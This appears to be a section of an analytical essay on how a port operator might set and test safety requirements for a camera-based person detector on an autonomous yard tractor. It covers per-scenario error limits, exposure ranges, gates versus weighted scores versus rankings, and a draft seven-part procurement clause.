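Most authors who address safety directly want both kinds of evidence. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee. He says machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, particularly where the risk is high.

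The National Academies trace the problem to the training objective, because minimising a network's average error can increase mistakes in rare situations while reducing them in common ones. The committee proposes dividing the whole operating domain into scenarios, setting a maximum error rate for each according to the possible harm, and collecting enough training data to meet it. Testers then verify each scenario separately. The operator does not have to decide whether rain counts as in-distribution, because rain has its own error limit.

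Dietterich's contrast is useful but slightly overstated, because safety engineers also consider frequency. Lohn describes how the car industry assigns safety levels from A to D, the strictest, based on the severity of injury, exposure to the dangerous situation, and the chance that somebody can regain control. For the most severe injuries and the least control, the level drops from D to A as exposure falls from high to very low. A rare condition can therefore have a looser limit. The operator similarly allows 3% in low sun but only 1% overall.

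To deal with uncertain exposure, the National Academies also suggest public datasets on which developers must keep risk, meaning harm multiplied by probability, below a tolerable level across a range of scenario mixes. The operator can apply the same idea by calculating how common low sun would have to become, in place of clear weather, before each detector exceeded the 1% average limit. Detector A would exceed it once low sun made up about 3.4% of encounters, and B at about 19%. One unusually sunny winter could therefore push A over the limit, while B has a wide margin.

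The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University funded the study of more than 500 models by Corso and colleagues. CSET concludes from it that most changes to training improved one measure of reliability and left the others unchanged. Starting from a pretrained network was an exception, because it improved robustness and several other measures with only a small loss of in-distribution accuracy. A buyer who ranked models by in-distribution accuracy alone would have counted that loss but not the gains.

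CSET adds that if the measured properties are only weakly correlated, improving them may not improve unmeasured ones, including performance in real use. Adding a standard robustness benchmark to an accuracy threshold may therefore not be enough, since a supplier could improve on both without making the tractor safer. CSET concludes that a single testing procedure for reliability would be a mistake and that requirements should depend on the use. For the operator, this means counting the people the system misses in the rain and low sun where the tractor works.

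### Safeguards around the detector

A fourth group of authors doubts that testing the detector alone can ever be enough. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that uses machine learning, advises engineers to treat learned models as unreliable components and to analyse the whole system in its surroundings.

Lohn supports this view by calculating that a network processing ten images a second would have to be right on 99.999997% of them to fail less than once in a thousand hours, the least strict hourly failure limit in aviation. The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 got more than one image in ten wrong. Corso and colleagues cite a later record accuracy of 90.94%, or about one error in eleven images. The National Academies similarly compare 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet with the one-in-a-billion error rate they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems.

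These comparisons exaggerate the gap. The 97% is a share of pictures, while aviation's one in a billion is a rate per flight hour. The 97% also probably counts a picture as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses, since Lohn puts single-guess accuracy in the high 80s. Both comparisons treat each wrong answer as a failure of the whole machine, although a tractor's software can miss a person in several frames and still stop in time. Lohn calls his figures a rough guidepost, and they are useful as one. Even with these corrections, a camera that misses 1% of people is far from the tractor's limit of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, so the laser scanner has to detect enough of the people the camera misses to meet that limit.

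George Pappas, who chaired the committee, told Frueh that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere. Restricting the domain changes which detector the operator should choose. If human drivers take over in rain and low sun, detector A misses 18 of the remaining 9,000 people a year and B misses 54, so ranking the detectors by accuracy leads to the right choice. Human drivers would be needed for about a tenth of the tractors' working time, assuming that encounters are spread evenly over the day.

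The tractor also has to detect when the restriction applies. The National Academies warn that a detector for leaving the operating domain will make errors of its own if it relies on machine learning. Low sun is easy to detect because software can calculate the sun's position from the date, the time and the tractor's heading, without using an image. This method would restrict the tractor unnecessarily on some cloudy evenings, but that is tolerable. Glare from a wet container would be harder to predict.

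Lohn points out that some machines have no safe way to stop working. A car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger, so it has to choose between swerving and staying on course even when its input is unfamiliar. For such a machine, recognising unfamiliar inputs is of limited value, and someone has to measure how well the detector works on them. A slow tractor can usually stop, so it doesn't need as good a detector as the car does.

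A vehicle can also respond to uncertainty without stopping. The National Academies suggest that a vehicle that can't confidently identify an object 100 metres ahead should approach slowly until its sensors get a better view, or turn up its headlights at night. Testers then have to test the whole vehicle rather than the detector alone, because a detector that gives an uncertain result at 30 metres and a correct one at 15 may be safe on a tractor that slows down but dangerous on one that doesn't.

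A detector still needs limits when there are safeguards, but the safeguards affect what those limits should be. The camera's 1% limit, for example, depends on the scanner. According to the National Academies, choosing an accuracy target is partly a matter of cost, since a developer can pay for more training data or for handling the remaining errors elsewhere. The operator could likewise buy a better scanner and relax the camera's limit, as long as it tests the two together.

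### Three ways to combine the results

The simplest way to use both kinds of evidence is to require a detector to meet every limit separately, which only B does. Good results in clear weather then can't compensate for poor ones in low sun.

A supplier can game the gates by defining the test conditions in its own favour. If it files low-sun recordings under "clear weather", detector A's miss rate for that category is 48 in 9,200, or 0.52%, and the results no longer show the low-sun problem. It could also fill the rain test with drizzle. The buyer therefore has to define each condition in measurable terms, such as millimetres of rain per hour or the angle between the camera and the sun.

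Gates also need a lot of data from rare conditions, especially if a good detector performs close to the limit. Each test in the table has at most a 5% chance of passing a detector that misses 3% of people in low sun.

| Low-sun test | Chance that B passes (misses 2.5%) | Chance that a detector missing 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 99 encounters, no misses | 8% | 37% |
| 303 encounters, at most 4 misses | 12% | 81% |
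| About 6,800 encounters, at most 180 misses | About 80% | Almost 100% |

B meets the ceiling, but the operator would struggle to show it. The fleet has about 200 low-sun encounters a year, so the longest test would take 34 years of ordinary driving. Showing that B's average of 0.67% is below 1% would take about 5,000 encounters in the usual mix, or six months. The operator can stage encounters to speed up the low-sun test, but it would do better to ask the supplier to reduce the low-sun rate to 1% and then run the test with 303 encounters.

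The second method is a weighted score. Corso and colleagues score familiar accuracy, robustness to shift, resistance to deliberate attack, calibration (how well stated confidence matches the share of right answers) and out-of-distribution detection, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall score is

score = *w*₁ × *s*₁ + *w*₂ × *s*₂ + … + *w*₅ × *s*₅

where each *s* is the score for one property and each *w* its weight. They write that the application should determine the weights, but use equal ones in their own analysis. They set no pass marks, because acceptable levels differ so much between uses.

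Applied to the yard with only the first two properties and equal weights, the formula ranks C first (0.993), then B (0.991) and A (0.952). C wins because the robustness ratio rewards a detector for being mediocre in clear weather. The formula also averages over different shifts instead of taking the worst one. This is meant to ensure that the top models do well under all of them, but a model that keeps 100%, 100% and 70% of its accuracy under three shifts has a higher average than one that keeps 89% under each.

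A supplier can raise such a score by improving only the property that takes the least work. Corso and colleagues found that *temperature scaling*, which adjusts a network's stated confidence after training without changing its answers, generally improved calibration and so raised the overall score. The supplier could therefore submit a detector that scores better but misses exactly the same people.

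The score requires few new recordings. A tester can measure calibration on familiar images, and resistance to attack on copies of those images altered with software. For unfamiliar inputs, Corso and colleagues, who describe the score as one tool among others, used pictures from other tasks and pure noise. This makes the score practical for researchers comparing training methods. However, an operator with a limit on injuries can't convert a score of 0.99 into the number of people the system would fail to detect.

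The third method sets a minimum accuracy in familiar conditions and ranks the detectors that meet it by their results in unfamiliar ones. With a 99% minimum in clear weather, A and B both qualify and B ranks first. But a ranking selects the best remaining candidate even if it isn't good enough. If B's supplier withdrew its offer, A would be selected despite missing 15% of people in low sun. The operator must also derive the minimum from the tolerable risk. If it raised the minimum to 99.5% because the best detector on the market can reach that, B would fail and A would be selected.

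Once suppliers have cleared the minimum, they can game this method by concentrating on the conditions that decide the ranking. How much data the method needs depends on how close the candidates are. Fewer than 100 low-sun encounters per detector would usually separate A from B. Separating B from a rival that misses 2% would take about 14,000 encounters per detector, for a difference of one missed person a year. In that case, the operator should choose by price or by the rate of needless stops.

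The operator can combine the first and third methods by using gates to decide which detectors are acceptable, then ranking only those that pass. This keeps the operator from choosing an unacceptable detector merely because the others are worse.

### A model clause

Tamponi and colleagues build on work by Freiesleben and Grote, who describe robustness as a relation between what must stay stable, what may change, where the system operates, and how much deviation is tolerable. A usable clause must specify all four. The following draft for the yard tractor uses invented numbers.

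1. An encounter begins when a person comes within 25 metres ahead of the tractor. The detector misses the encounter if it has not raised an alarm by the last moment at which the tractor can stop.
2. The detector shall miss at most 1% of all encounters. It shall meet this limit for every mix in which rain makes up 5 to 12% of encounters, low sun 1 to 5%, and clear weather the rest.
3. The detector shall miss at most 3% of encounters in rain and at most 3% in low sun.
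4. In each of the three conditions, the detector shall cause at most one needless stop per eight operating hours.
5. The buyer shall test each limit on independent encounters that the supplier has not seen. Before testing, the buyer shall fix the number of encounters and permitted misses so that a detector exactly at the limit passes no more than 5% of the time.
6. If the detector rejects an image, or if conditions differ from the three listed, the tractor shall stop and record the event.
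7. A pass applies only to the tested versions of the camera, software, network and thresholds. The supplier shall announce every change, and the buyer may repeat any test the change could affect.

Part 1 prevents the supplier from reporting recall per frame or counting an alarm that came too late. An annex should define rain and low sun just as precisely.

The range in part 2 protects the operator against unusual weather. For a detector that does worse in rain and low sun than in clear weather, the hardest permitted mix is 83% clear weather, 12% rain and 5% low sun. In that mix, A averages 1.40% and B averages 0.74%. The tester can draw encounters in those proportions and run a single test of the average.

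The ceilings in part 3 protect people who often meet the tractor in the same unfavourable condition, such as a crew that starts work at sunrise. At 3%, they face three times the average risk the operator accepts. The factor of three is a value judgement, which the operator should discuss with its staff before it signs. Part 4 is necessary because a detector could avoid missing anyone by reporting a person in every image.

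Part 5 gives the buyer control of the evidence. The National Academies recommend that a separate team write its own data requirements for testing and collect its own data. They also suggest that several teams write requirements independently, because agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are sound. A small port could ask a shift supervisor and an outside engineer to independently list the yard's difficult conditions, then test the system under every condition on either list.

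Part 6 deals with conditions that nobody listed. The National Academies distinguish between reliability under expected conditions, robustness to modest departures from them, and resilience to unforeseen events. They consider resilience largely neglected in machine learning. The first five parts test reliability and robustness, but no test before delivery can cover every unlisted condition. The operator can at least learn from the recorded stops which conditions to add to the list, and the supplier can then collect data and retrain. If the tractor drives on in an unlisted condition, no stop is recorded, so the operator also needs staff to report near misses.

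Part 7 doesn't require the buyer to repeat every test after a small change. New software for the user display needs no test, but a new lens affects every limit in the clause.

A European or international standard for yard vehicles could adopt the same seven parts. It could set the definitions and the confidence level and require testing on unseen data, but each port would have to supply its own exposure ranges, because low sun is a bigger problem in Rotterdam in December than in Singapore. The standard would also have to set the tolerable risk or name who sets it. The EU's AI Act currently requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Completing part 3 would at least require a supplier to give a number for low sun, which the buyer could check.
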